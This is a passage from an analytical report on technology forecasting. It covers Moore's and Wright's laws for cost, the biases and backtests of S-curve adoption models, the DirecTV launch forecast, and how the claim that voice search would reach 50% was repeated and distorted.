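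Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because production has usually grown exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses solar panel data in which log cost fell by 0.121 a year while log cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Cumulative production therefore doubled about every 2.2 years, and cost fell by about 23% with each doubling. That is the same trend as a fall of 11% per year, and the two rates give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that pace.

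Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, on 51 products and found Wright's only slightly better. They explained that the two are hard to tell apart because cumulative production tracks time closely. Even when annual production jumps around, the running total is much smoother, because each year adds only a part to everything made before.

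The small advantage of Wright's law is also less useful in practice, because Lafond and colleagues assumed in these tests that the forecaster already knew future production. A real forecaster would have to predict it, which for a consumer product means predicting sales, and IDC got tablet sales badly wrong. Someone who wants a cost for a given year can reasonably use Moore's law, which doesn't require a production forecast.

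The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more when production growth changes. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know whether extra production would make it cheaper. Wright's law implies that it would, if the relationship between production and cost is causal. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that if solar and wind kept expanding at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so expansion has to slow before then. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12–15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth. They regard the best method as an open question.

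### The consumer goods in the data

Very little of this evidence concerns things that households buy. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies include black-and-white televisions, electric ranges, Japanese beer, American cars and American milk. Lafond and colleagues note that the series for cars and milk measure performance instead of cost. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, televisions, ranges and beer account for 350 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about 5%. The milk series runs for 79 years and supplies 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, so the main finding does not depend on milk's large share.

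The table shows the errors that the basic formula gives for the drift and noise Farmer and Lafond estimated from each full series. It includes computer memory for comparison. Observed errors would probably be somewhat larger, for the reasons above.

| Product | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Forecast change over ten years | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −7% | −50% | 1.4 |
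| Japanese beer | 18 | −3% | −26% | 1.2 |
| Electric ranges | 22 | −2% | −18% | 1.2 |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | −36% | −99% | 3.9 |

Household goods look more predictable than memory chips because their costs move less. Farmer and Lafond found this pattern across the whole data set, where faster improvement went along with more noise. Nagy and colleagues list beer and refined sugar among the technologies with the best forecasts. That can mean little, since Farmer and Lafond dropped sugar because it showed no significant trend. For televisions and beer, the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law made almost no difference. Lafond and colleagues estimated the unexplained yearly noise for televisions at 0.072 under Moore's law and 0.074 under Wright's law, and for beer at 0.042 and 0.043.

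A fairer test of the trend line is whether it beats a forecast of no change. Future shocks affect both forecasts equally, so the comparison depends on the drift, μ. Assuming no change adds μ²h² to the squared error, while estimating the drift from m years of data adds K²h²/m. The trend line is therefore more accurate on average if the drift is larger than K/√m. With five years of data, this threshold is 0.036 for televisions, which have a drift of 0.07, and 0.018 for electric ranges, which have a drift of 0.02. For electric ranges, assuming constant prices would have been almost as accurate as using the trend line.

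### What other backtests found

Tsai and colleagues looked for every study that extrapolated a technology trend and checked the result against data not used in the fitting. Their search of publications from 1990 to 2022 returned 5,498 articles, of which 25 met the criteria. Growth curves, which include exponentials and S-curves, were the most common methods, followed by machine learning (in which they include linear regression) and statistical time-series models.

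No method was consistently best. In one of the 25 studies, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) forecast patents for two welding technologies, and an S-curve did best for one while an automated time-series model did best for the other. Smith and Agrawal (2015) also found that no model was consistently best across three groups of computing patents. Several studies introduced a new model and found that it outperformed older ones on the authors' own data. These results are weak evidence for any one of the new models, because researchers are less likely to publish a new model that performs worse than existing ones.

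Eight of the 25 studies forecast counts of patents or scientific papers, which measure research activity and may be weak evidence of what a technology costs or can do. Tsai and colleagues also excluded studies of adoption, so their review doesn't help predict whether people will take up a product.

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with extrapolations of Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The extrapolations came closer to actual costs overall, but both approaches underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts slightly overestimated progress in the long run, so forecasters can't apply one simple correction to every trend line.

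Sood and colleagues (2012) tested ten models on 25 technologies in six markets, including computer displays, printers and lighting. Their model, which treats progress as sudden steps separated by flat periods, had lower errors over the last five years of data than Moore's law or the S-curves. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) supports the idea that progress comes in steps with a much larger data set, catalogue records for 1.74 million electronic components. For each specification, such as memory clock speed, M'Hamdi and Jeong tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted an advance whenever that level improved by more than about 26% between one observation and the next. In a detailed sample of 29 specifications, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance,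 an average of 79% of the improvement came in the first year.

A smooth trend averages over jumps and pauses, and is a poor guide to whether a jump will come next year. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict the jumps for 204 specifications, training on earlier years and testing on each year from 2005 to 2023. One model used only the specification's history, and another added 20 market indicators, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers.

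The market indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it ranked a case with an advance above a case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. In 2016 the simple model scored 0.62 and the larger one 0.50. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave advances a 20–30% chance, averaging 24%, they happened 11% of the time. Nagy and colleagues found something similar with their combined law, but for cost rather than performance. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices or quantities sold, which might have been more informative.

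### When part of the cost stops falling

A device's total cost can depart from its trend even when the cost of every component follows its own. Suppose a device costs $100, of which $50 is for chips that get 10% cheaper each year and $50 is for assembly and shipping, whose cost never changes. The total falls by 5% in the first year. Extending that 5% annual decline for 20 years gives a cost of about $36. But by then the chips would cost about $6 and assembly and shipping would still cost $50, for a total of about $56.

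Baumgärtner and Farmer found this pattern in wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen at all on average. They suggest this may be because bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to put up. They forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. Solar has no such floor in the data so far, since panel costs and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

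They tested the wind result by removing the most recent data, forecasting again, and comparing the forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts and outcomes were statistically equivalent. For the global trends, they rely on the earlier backtests across many technologies, because wind and solar alone provide only two short series, too little for a meaningful test. They also report that actual renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% ranges forecast by Farmer and Lafond's method. Farmer is an author of both papers, but the solar comparison above gives a similar result.

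### Survivors, and products nobody wants

All the large cost backtests described here draw on the same Santa Fe database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate databases. Nagy and colleagues chose technologies by availability, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" because they took their series from examples in the literature. Collections of adoption curves have the same bias, since a product that fails quickly leaves no long series.

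Farmer and Lafond's screening adds another bias. To decide which technologies were improving, they used each full series, including the years they later forecast. The 13 technologies they dropped include petrol, crude oil, maize, gas ranges and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year on average. A forecaster in the middle of one of those series could not have known that it would fail the test. The screening also favours the trend line over a forecast of no change, because a series passes when its drift is large relative to its noise. Their results therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that got cheaper, and a new product may not get cheaper.

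Unit cost is an imperfect measure of progress. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of a television set does not reflect how greatly sets have improved over the years, and they think better data would make the forecasts more accurate. They tested unit cost because it is comparable across technologies, so their error formula may not apply to measures of performance, including the ones people extrapolate for AI.

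An accurate cost forecast does not show whether people will buy the product. Tablet sales, for example, stopped growing even as prices fell. Wright's law uses production to predict cost but does not predict production itself. Farmer and Lafond did extrapolate the growth of solar energy, and their simple projection had it reaching 20% of energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error range for that figure because their early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

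## Can early sales show how far a product will spread?

Early sales show how fast a product is spreading, but rarely how far it will spread. Farmer and Lafond could extrapolate the cost of a solar panel without knowing any end point, but adoption has a ceiling, which a long-range forecast has to estimate.

### Four curves and their assumptions

Forecasters often estimate the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the sales so far. The table shows four common curves, adapted from Wagenvoort's 2026 Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. Current adoption is y, the ceiling is L, ln is the natural logarithm, and the forecaster estimates the other letters from data.

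| Curve | New adopters per year | Adoption grows fastest at |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | k × y × (1 − y/L) | 50% of the ceiling |
| Gompertz | k × y × ln(L/y) | 37% of the ceiling |
| Bertalanffy-Richards | k × y × (1 − (y/L)^β) | 46% of the ceiling, if β = 2/3 |
| Bass | (p + q × y/L) × (L − y) | just under 50%, if q is much larger than p |

On the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has lost a tenth of its initial value at 10% of the ceiling and half of it at 50%. On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls steeply even when the product is new. It halves between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, so the curve never has a period of steady exponential growth. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve adds a parameter, β, that controls how early growth slows. With β = 1 it is the logistic curve, and with smaller values growth slows earlier.

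The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, is a standard model of how consumer products spread. It separates people who buy on their own initiative, at rate p, from people who copy existing owners, at rate q. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, about 2% of eventual buyers buy unprompted in the first year, most later buyers copy existing owners, and sales peak after about seven years. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve. The model suits products with no close competitor, according to *The Bass Model*, a set of teaching notes.

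All four curves level off at a fixed ceiling, but the real ceiling may move or not exist at all. Falling prices can bring in buyers who could not afford the product before, and population growth raises the number of possible owners.

The choice of curve matters even after sales have peaked. Suppose first-time sales of a product peak when 10% of households own it. A forecaster using the logistic curve would conclude that the product was halfway to a ceiling of 20%, while one using the Gompertz curve would expect a ceiling of about 27%. The peak in first-time sales is also harder to spot in shipment counts, like the ones for tablets, because they include replacements for old devices.

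### Why early data fit many ceilings

Suppose a product's adoption initially grew by 30% a year along a logistic curve, and 3% of households now own it. If the ceiling is 30% of households, adoption is now growing at 27% a year. If the ceiling is 60%, it is growing at 28.5%, and if the ceiling is 90%, at 29%. A forecaster has to infer a threefold difference in eventual ownership from a difference of two percentage points in current growth. A survey that misstates ownership by 5% each year can shift the measured growth rate by more than two points.

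The forecaster also has to estimate the initial growth rate from the same few figures, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. Many curves fit the data almost equally well, from those with a low ceiling that the product reaches soon to those with a high ceiling that it reaches much later. Wagenvoort calls this a flat ridge. Early data can pin down the growth rate and the amount of noise, because both are visible in the part of the curve that has already happened. Solar output is still growing almost exponentially, and Wagenvoort estimates that it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 14% of the way to its ceiling. The ceiling might therefore be seven times current output or more than 300 times. Growth in wind power has started to slow, and his estimate for wind is 12% to 63%, which gives a much narrower range for the ceiling, about 1.6 to 8 times current output.

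Household products have also changed pace after their early years. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, measured how quickly 18 products spread in the United States. The times below are those speeds converted into years for six of the products.

| Product | Years from launch to 10% of households | Years from 10% to 30% | Years from 30% to 50% |
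|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Home air conditioning | 28 | 12 | 5 |
| Washing machine | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Clothes dryer | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| Videotape recorder | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Personal computer | 11 | 10 | 4 |

The clothes dryer and the videotape recorder both took about 19 years to reach a tenth of households. The recorder then took five more years to reach half of households, while the dryer took 18 more. The personal computer had the fastest start of the six, but the recorder later spread faster. A logistic curve fitted to the dishwasher's growth from 10% to 30% would not have predicted that the next 20 points would take two and a half times as long. All 18 products passed 50%, so the table shows only how much the pace varied among products that succeeded.

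### Why fitted ceilings tend to come out low

Early sales data are consistent with many possible ceilings, but the fitted ceiling is usually too low. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) investigated why estimates from the Bass model kept changing as companies added new data. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already bought the product, as if sales were about to stop.

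Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as the data came in. On average, each 10% increase in the number of adopters went with a 5% increase in the estimated ceiling, the eventual number of adopters. At that rate, the estimate would rise by about 40% while the number of adopters doubled. The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong choice of model could not explain it. In conditions typical of marketing data, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the imitation rate by 30%. The bias grew with noisier data, fewer observations and greater distance from the ceiling. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to make the model more realistic and fitted it to six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

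Wagenvoort used simulations to test how the error in estimating a product's ceiling changes as the product spreads. He generated logistic curves with a known ceiling, added random noise, and fitted 50 yearly observations that ended somewhere between 1% and 95% of the ceiling, repeating this 10,000 times for each end point. When the data ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true value. Half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true value, so even a fairly lucky forecaster would have been far too low. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

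These results come from a fitting method that assumed the same kind of noise as the simulation contained, which a real forecaster would not know. Wagenvoort also tried a common method, least squares on the raw adoption figures. The median estimate at 5% was then 0.7 times the true ceiling, which is less biased than with the first method. However, a quarter of the estimates were more than 20 times too high, which made the average estimate much too high.

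The size of the bias also depends on how noisy the data are. In one version of Wagenvoort's simulation, with errors of about 10% of current adoption, the estimates were approximately unbiased from the start, although he calls the bias a fundamental property of fitting S-curves to incomplete data. He raised the noise to about 28% to make the bias appear. Real adoption data are often noisy enough for the bias to matter, but a forecaster with unusually clean data may have less reason to raise the estimate.

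Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, found from simulations and 12 real data sets that the estimated ceiling can fall rather than rise as data accumulate. This happens when adoption peaks early and then has a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model predicts, and it suggests that the early estimates were too high. Raising every fitted ceiling would therefore make some forecasts worse.

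Wagenvoort tested a more careful correction. It simulates many products with a known ceiling and the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, measures how far the fitting method misses that ceiling, and adjusts the real estimate by the same proportion. In simulations at 5% of the ceiling, this raised the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true value. The correction works less well when the noise is high, and the forecaster must know what kind of noise the data contain. Wagenvoort applied it to electric cars using only 15 yearly observations and presents the result as an illustration of the method.

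He also suggests that the bias explains Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Fitted curves err in a somewhat similar way, because their growth rates are slightly too high and their ceilings much too low. In the simulation where the estimated ceilings were 0.4 times the true value, forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling followed the real curve until about 20% and then fell below it.

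This explains the long-run half of the law better than the short-run half. In the same simulations, the median estimate of the growth rate was within 1% of the true value, so the short-run overestimate was too small to account for the excitement that surrounds many new products. The explanation also applies only to people who fit curves, and Wagenvoort suggests it as a complement to psychological explanations.

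### A backtest on 120 technologies

Simulations can reveal a method's bias, but testing whether S-curves describe adoption well enough to forecast it requires data on real products. Wagenvoort, Joel Dyer, François Lafond and Doyne Farmer collected 1,362 adoption series and kept 120 technologies.

The team required at least ten observations of each technology, including five from before it reached 35% of its estimated ceiling. Each technology also had to have reached at least 80% of that ceiling, so that they could check the forecasts. They cut off any later decline, dropped duplicates, and removed 34 series with erratic data or no convincing sign of levelling off. The remaining technologies range from canals and medieval monasteries to vaccines and mobile phones. Only four are household technologies, such as dishwashers and flush toilets, and ten more are in information and communication.

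A Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3 explained 93% of the variation after adjustment for each technology's speed, timing and ceiling. That result describes complete histories, and a forecaster with early data does not know those three values. The backtest therefore made forecasts from the date when each technology had reached a given share of its ceiling. Sixty-eight technologies had enough observations for forecasts from 5% of the ceiling.

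The method combined early data with a starting assumption, or prior, about how far a technology typically has left to grow. When the data covered very little of the curve, the prior mostly determined the forecast, so the method avoided the low ceilings that ordinary curve fitting produces.

Wagenvoort and colleagues report that forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were typically accurate to within a factor of two, but their detailed results show somewhat larger errors. The table gives the median error as a factor, so 2.5 means that half of the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of more than 2.5.

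| Curve | Error at 10% of the ceiling | At 25% | At 50% | At 70% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy-Richards | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Gompertz | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

An error of 2.4 times at the ceiling is large for a company planning a factory. If the forecast is 25% of households, the outcome could easily be 10% or 60%. That accuracy is still impressive for a forecast that may look decades ahead. Forecasts also improved as more of the curve became visible. Averaged over all later stages, the median error for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve fell from about 2.5 times for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling to 2.1 at 10%, 1.8 at 25% and 1.4 at 50%.

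The Gompertz curve's forecasts were too low, as expected from its assumption that growth slows early. When adoption was at 5% of its ceiling, the curve's typical forecast was about half the actual figure. Yet from 10% onwards it had the smallest average errors of the three curves. Wagenvoort attributes this to a kind of luck, because the curve's tendency to forecast too low partly cancelled random errors in the other direction. Its stated ranges were also far too narrow. The Bertalanffy-Richards ranges were somewhat too narrow, especially for how high adoption might go, so the team used the backtest results to widen them. The adjustment worked about as well for technologies left out of its calculation.

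The Bass model's forecasts were much too low, and its forecast ranges were poor. Wagenvoort draws no strong conclusion because the test used a prior chosen for other curves and fixed the ratio between imitation and independent buying. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, found the Bass and logistic models the best of four on 25 technologies that were losing ground to newer ones, though a straight line through the last three observations did as well or better at short horizons. Forecasting a product's decline is a different task from forecasting its spread, but the result is a reason not to rule out the Bass model.

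S-curves do less well against simple benchmarks when the data are not about adoption. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of scientific papers in different technical fields. S-curves did about as well as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values and changes. For a minority of emerging technologies, though, the S-curve errors were about a hundred times larger. Paper counts don't measure purchases, so this is weak evidence about consumer products, but it fits the finding that S-curves are least reliable when a technology is young.

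### The products missing from the backtest

A forecaster does not know when a new product has reached 5% of its ceiling. The backtest could use that point only because the ceiling was already known. If 3% of households own a device, those households may be 5% of its eventual owners or nearly all of them.

The 120 technologies are mostly successes. No rule excluded products with low ceilings, but a product that failed within a few years would not have had the required ten observations. Wagenvoort acknowledges this selection bias and says the results are conditional on a technology following an S-curve. The team got similar results when they repeated the backtest with 154 technologies, restoring most of the series they had removed by judgement, which shows that those judgements made little difference. The repeat does not test the method on failures, because the restored series include technologies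 that were still growing, such as lithium-ion batteries and satellite launches.

Comparing the S-curves with a forecast of no change shows how much their accuracy depends on testing them on successful technologies. Among the 120 technologies, a no-change forecast made when adoption was at 5% of its ceiling would have been too low by a factor of ten once adoption reached 50%. Any of the S-curves would have been much better. For a product that had already stalled, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right, while an S-curve with a prior based on successful technologies would have been far too high.

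The same selection can explain why studies of fitted S-curves find forecasts that are too low, while forecasts for untested products are often too high. Suppose ten new products each reach 3% of households after five years. Four eventually reach 60%, and six stay at 3%. A forecaster who predicts 40% for all ten will be too low for the four successes but too high overall, because the average outcome is about 26%. Twenty years later, only the four successes have long records in a database, so anyone who backtests the forecaster's method on those records will conclude that it is too pessimistic.

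Forecasters who fit an S-curve to early sales often get a ceiling near the current total, while those who extend recent growth may assume no ceiling at all. IDC's 2013 tablet forecast extended recent growth without a ceiling for the years it covered. It was too high even though tablets were a successful product that had already sold hundreds of millions of units, so selection bias alone does not explain every overestimate.

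Even a successful technology can depart from its early adoption curve. Wagenvoort chose nuclear power as a hard case and tested it separately. It grew rapidly in the 1970s, then slowed abruptly after major accidents and tighter regulation. A forecaster could not have predicted the accidents from early adoption figures.

### DirecTV and forecasts made before launch

If early sales cannot show how many people will eventually buy a product, a forecaster needs other information. The best-known example in consumer marketing is the forecast for DirecTV, a US satellite television service that launched in 1994. In *DIRECTV*, Bass et al. (2001) describe making the forecast in 1992, when there were no sales to extrapolate. They used the Bass model and took its parameters partly from a survey of what potential customers said they would do and partly from "guessing by analogy". According to the University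 of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action*, the analogies were the histories of similar services.

In the Bass model, each year's forecast is proportional to the ceiling. If a forecaster estimates from a survey that 20 million households will eventually subscribe and only 10 million do, the forecast will be twice the actual figure in every year, provided that the two rates are right. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the survey, and people do not always buy what they say they will.

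Bass et al. judged their forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. The US market as a whole grew from 400,000 satellite customers in 1994 to 10 million in 1999, according to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*. Satellite Today (2000) put the total at about 12 million on 1 January 2000, with DirecTV holding 70%, or roughly 8.4 million subscribers.

The forecast is good evidence that a company can make a useful prediction without any sales data, but weaker evidence for the Bass model in particular. Media analysts quoted around the launch in Time's *Cable Gets Dished* expected 8 million to 10 million satellite customers by 2000, which was also close to the outcome, though a little low. Bass et al. were also judging their own work, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. The Notre Dame account lists other successes for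 the model, including a forecast of music CD sales in the 1980s. It also includes a 1980 forecast of solar battery adoption by the US Department of Energy, which found the outlook poor and postponed its plans to introduce the batteries widely. That forecast can't be counted as a success or a failure, because nobody can know how the batteries would have sold.

The DirecTV forecast also covered only five years, which was too short to test its ceiling. At the start of 2000, Satellite Today cited a projection of almost 30 million satellite subscribers by the end of 2005, two and a half times the number at the time. A forecast with a ceiling that is much too low or much too high can still be accurate for the first five years.

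The time between a product's development and its launch can also help forecasters before many sales have accumulated. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied this gap for consumer durables, such as household appliances. Products with a longer gap had fewer early independent buyers and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding the gap to a Bass forecast made it significantly more accurate early in the product's life. This helps to predict when sales will peak, which is easier than predicting how many households will eventually buy.

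## Did voice assistants replace screens?

Voice assistants did not replace screens, and the best-known forecasts that they would rested on very little evidence. Those forecasts also conflated the claim that people would speak their requests instead of typing them with the claim that they would listen to answers instead of reading them. Someone who taps the microphone on a phone, asks for a nearby restaurant and reads the results has stopped typing but is still using a screen. According to SISTRIX, which sells search-analysis software, Google treats this as an ordinary web search. A request that gets a spoken answer does not appear in the statistics Google gives website owners.

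### From Baidu to "50% by 2020"

In September 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the magazine Fast Company that he expected at least half of all searches to use speech or images within five years if progress continued "at its current rate". About 10% of Baidu's queries were then spoken, and a much smaller share used images. *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019), by the marketing agency Adviso, quotes the passage. VentureBeat (2014) reported the same forecast from a talk Ng gave that month, and China Internet Watch (2014) reported it from Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, at the company's annual conference. Baidu was building speech and image search at the time, so it had an interest in the forecast.

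The phrase "at its current rate" makes the forecast sound like a naive extrapolation, but it isn't clear what was being extrapolated. Adviso says Baidu's voice search had reached 10% in about two years, or five percentage points a year. Continuing at that pace gives 35% in 2019, so images would have had to supply the other 15% of the forecast 50%. Exponential growth from 10% to 50% in five years requires 38% a year. "Progress" could also have meant progress in the technology, in which case the forecast wasn't based on a usage trend.

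Ng and Li had reasons to expect fast growth in China. Chinese characters are awkward to enter on a small touch screen (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Many of Baidu's users were also going online for the first time, on phones, and had never learned to search by typing. Neither reason applied to Americans who had been typing for twenty years.

Other publications then repeated the forecast. The venture capitalist Mary Meeker included it in her 2016 *Internet Trends* report, correctly crediting it to Ng and applying it to voice and images combined, according to Quartz's *Mary Meeker's 2016 internet trends report* (2016). The deadline had become 2020, although five years from September 2014 is September 2019. The Week's *Prepare for a future with fewer cars, search bars, and smartphones* credited the forecast to Meeker and restarted the five-year period.

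Later versions of the prediction left out images. Bizibl's *Just say it*, an undated marketing article, claimed that half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020 and attributed the claim to the measurement company comScore. A marketer tweeted the same claim from a conference on 3 November 2016, also crediting comScore, according to a post by the agency Edit. The polling company YouGov repeated it, as did Stewart (2019) in *Speaking up*, an article for a mobile marketing magazine. In January 2020 the search specialist Brodie Clark asked comScore about the prediction, and the company replied that it had never published it and that it was Ng's. SISTRIX had also looked through comScore's own study of voice and found no such prediction.

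By that point, people repeating the forecast had dropped its author, its country, its condition about the rate of progress, and its mention of images. Omitting images matters most for scoring. If 30% of searches had been spoken and 25% had used images, Ng's forecast would have been right, but the version attributed to comScore would have been wrong.

Some people who repeated the number doubted it. Edit calculated that Google would handle about 2.4 trillion searches in 2020 if its growth continued, so 1.2 trillion would have to be spoken to make up half. It concluded that this would take a huge change in behaviour and advised caution about the figure, but it remained enthusiastic about voice search.

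Ng's original forecast is hard to assess because, as Adviso found in 2019, neither Baidu nor Google had recently published the share of searches made by voice. SISTRIX says that Ng "wasn't right at all", but its only evidence is that Baidu did not lead Chinese voice search, which doesn't show how many of Baidu's own queries were spoken.

### Gartner's screenless browsing

The research firm Gartner (2016) predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. It argued that devices such as the Amazon Echo and Google Home free the hands and eyes, so people could go online while driving, cooking or exercising.

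Gartner's forecast could have come true without voice assistants replacing any screen use. Suppose someone browses on a screen 100 times a month and adds 43 spoken sessions in the car and the kitchen. Spoken sessions are then 43 out of 143, or about 30%, but the person uses a screen as often as before. Stewart's article reported the forecast as 30% of searches needing no screen, rather than 30% of sessions.

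SISTRIX traced Gartner's number to a 2014 Google survey about how teenagers use voice search on phones. The survey described the habits of people who already used voice search and did not report what share of people used it. Gartner called its assumptions "provocative". When it presented the list, it also claimed that 78% of its predictions from earlier years had been accurate, according to CMO Australia's *Gartner's 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*. Gartner scored those predictions itself, as Kurzweil did to get his 86%.

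There is no standard count of screenless browsing sessions, and it is unclear whether asking Alexa to switch off a light would qualify as one. Still, the forecast was very probably far too high. In a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American mobile users, which Adviso cites, 40% never used voice for searches or commands. If that was still true in 2020 and everyone browsed equally often, the other 60% would have had to do half of their browsing without a screen for the forecast to come true.

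### What share of searches are spoken?

The most quoted measurement is Google's statement in May 2016 that one in five searches in its app on American Android phones was spoken. Search Engine Watch's *What does Meeker's Internet Trends report tell us about voice search?* (2016) lists it alongside a 25% figure for searches from the Windows 10 taskbar. Each figure covers only one way of searching on one operating system. A year later, CNN's *Hey Siri -- will I even need to type search terms in the future?* (2017) reported the 20% as a share of all mobile searches and described voice as becoming more popular than typing.

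Google's number is also inflated because, according to SISTRIX, it included device commands such as calling a contact or setting an alarm, which most people would not call searches. The 2018 survey also mixed searches with commands. Its 23% figure is the share of people who used voice daily, not the share of queries made by voice, so someone who makes one voice request a day and types thirty queries counts as a daily voice user.

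There is only a rough estimate of the share of all searches made by voice around 2020. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019) puts it at about 13% for 2019 but gives no source. It adds that reaching 50% would take 1.3 billion more spoken queries a day, which implies about 3.5 billion searches a day in total. Edit reports two trillion Google searches a year in 2016, or 5.5 billion a day, so the estimate may have combined numbers from different years.

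The closest thing to a current test of Ng's forecast comes from Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with a conversational AI model. Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* (May 2026) says that more than one in six AI Mode searches in the United States use something other than text, including voice, images and video. Google's blog post about the report gives the figure as one in six American searches, without limiting it to AI Mode. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage Numbers After One Year* (2026) correctly limits the figure to AI Mode searches.

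| Date | What the figure covers | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Baidu queries that were spoken | about 10% | VentureBeat |
| 2016 | Searches in Google's app on US Android phones that were spoken, with commands | 20% | Search Engine Watch |
| 2016 | Windows 10 taskbar searches that were spoken | 25% | Search Engine Watch |
| 2018 | US mobile users who spoke a search or command daily | 23% | Adviso |
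| 2019 | All searches that were spoken, unsourced estimate | about 13% | ICS-digital |
| 2026 | US AI Mode searches using voice, images or video | over 17% | Google |

Each row measures something slightly different, so the rows can't be read as a trend. But the last row, from nearly twelve years after Ng spoke, covers speech and images together in a product designed for both. Its figure of 17% is about a third of the 50% he expected within five years, and the share for voice alone must be lower.

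### Smart speakers

Smart speakers are a cleaner test because ownership is easy to define. Amazon's Echo, which uses the Alexa assistant, was the first to sell widely. According to Quartz, about 5% of Amazon's American customers owned one in 2016. Meeker's slides that year showed the Echo's rising sales beside the iPhone's expected decline. Search Engine Watch doubted that the Echo was replacing the iPhone, since the speaker stays at home and has no display.

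By 2017, 13% of US households owned a smart speaker, according to Resignal's *Is voice really the future of search?* (2018). Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* noted that the speakers were spreading faster than smartphones and tablets had at a similar stage. Adobe's *Rethinking Brand Building In The Era Of Voice* (2018) forecast that 55% of households would own one by 2022. Reaching that level from 13% would take 33% growth a year for five years.

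Edison Research found that 35% of US adults owned a smart speaker in 2022, and its figures for the next two years were similar. The forecast counted households rather than adults, so the comparison is inexact, but it was too high by a factor of roughly 1.6. That is a smaller error than IDC's for tablets, and a product that reaches a third of adults in eight years is a success. The early comparison with smartphones was also accurate, but it did not show where adoption would level off.

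Owners mostly used the speakers for small tasks. The advertising trade body IAB (2018) listed weather, music, reminders, hands-free directions and control of other devices among the main uses. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing* found that people mostly gave assistants commands rather than asking questions or searching for things. However, MediaPost (2016) reported that 30% of queries to the voice app Hound were for general information and 22% for local information. Hound's users had chosen to install an assistant, though, and were probably keener on the technology than most speaker owners.

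Adobe had also predicted that consumers would stop looking for products themselves and let their assistants find them. Adviso reported in 2019 that almost nobody bought anything through Alexa. This was expensive for Amazon, which had priced the devices low and hoped to earn money from how people used them. Business Insider reported in 2022 that the division containing Alexa had lost more than $3 billion in a single quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's whole devices business, which also makes Kindles and Fire TV sticks, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Owners could still be satisfied with their speakers while bringing in no revenue, for example if they only asked for the weather every morning.

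### Better recognition and the choice to speak

Speech recognition itself improved about as fast as its supporters expected. Its accuracy rose from about 70% to 90% in the five years to 2016, according to Meeker's figures in Quartz, and CNN put it at about 95% a year later. Extrapolation often works well for performance trends like this one.

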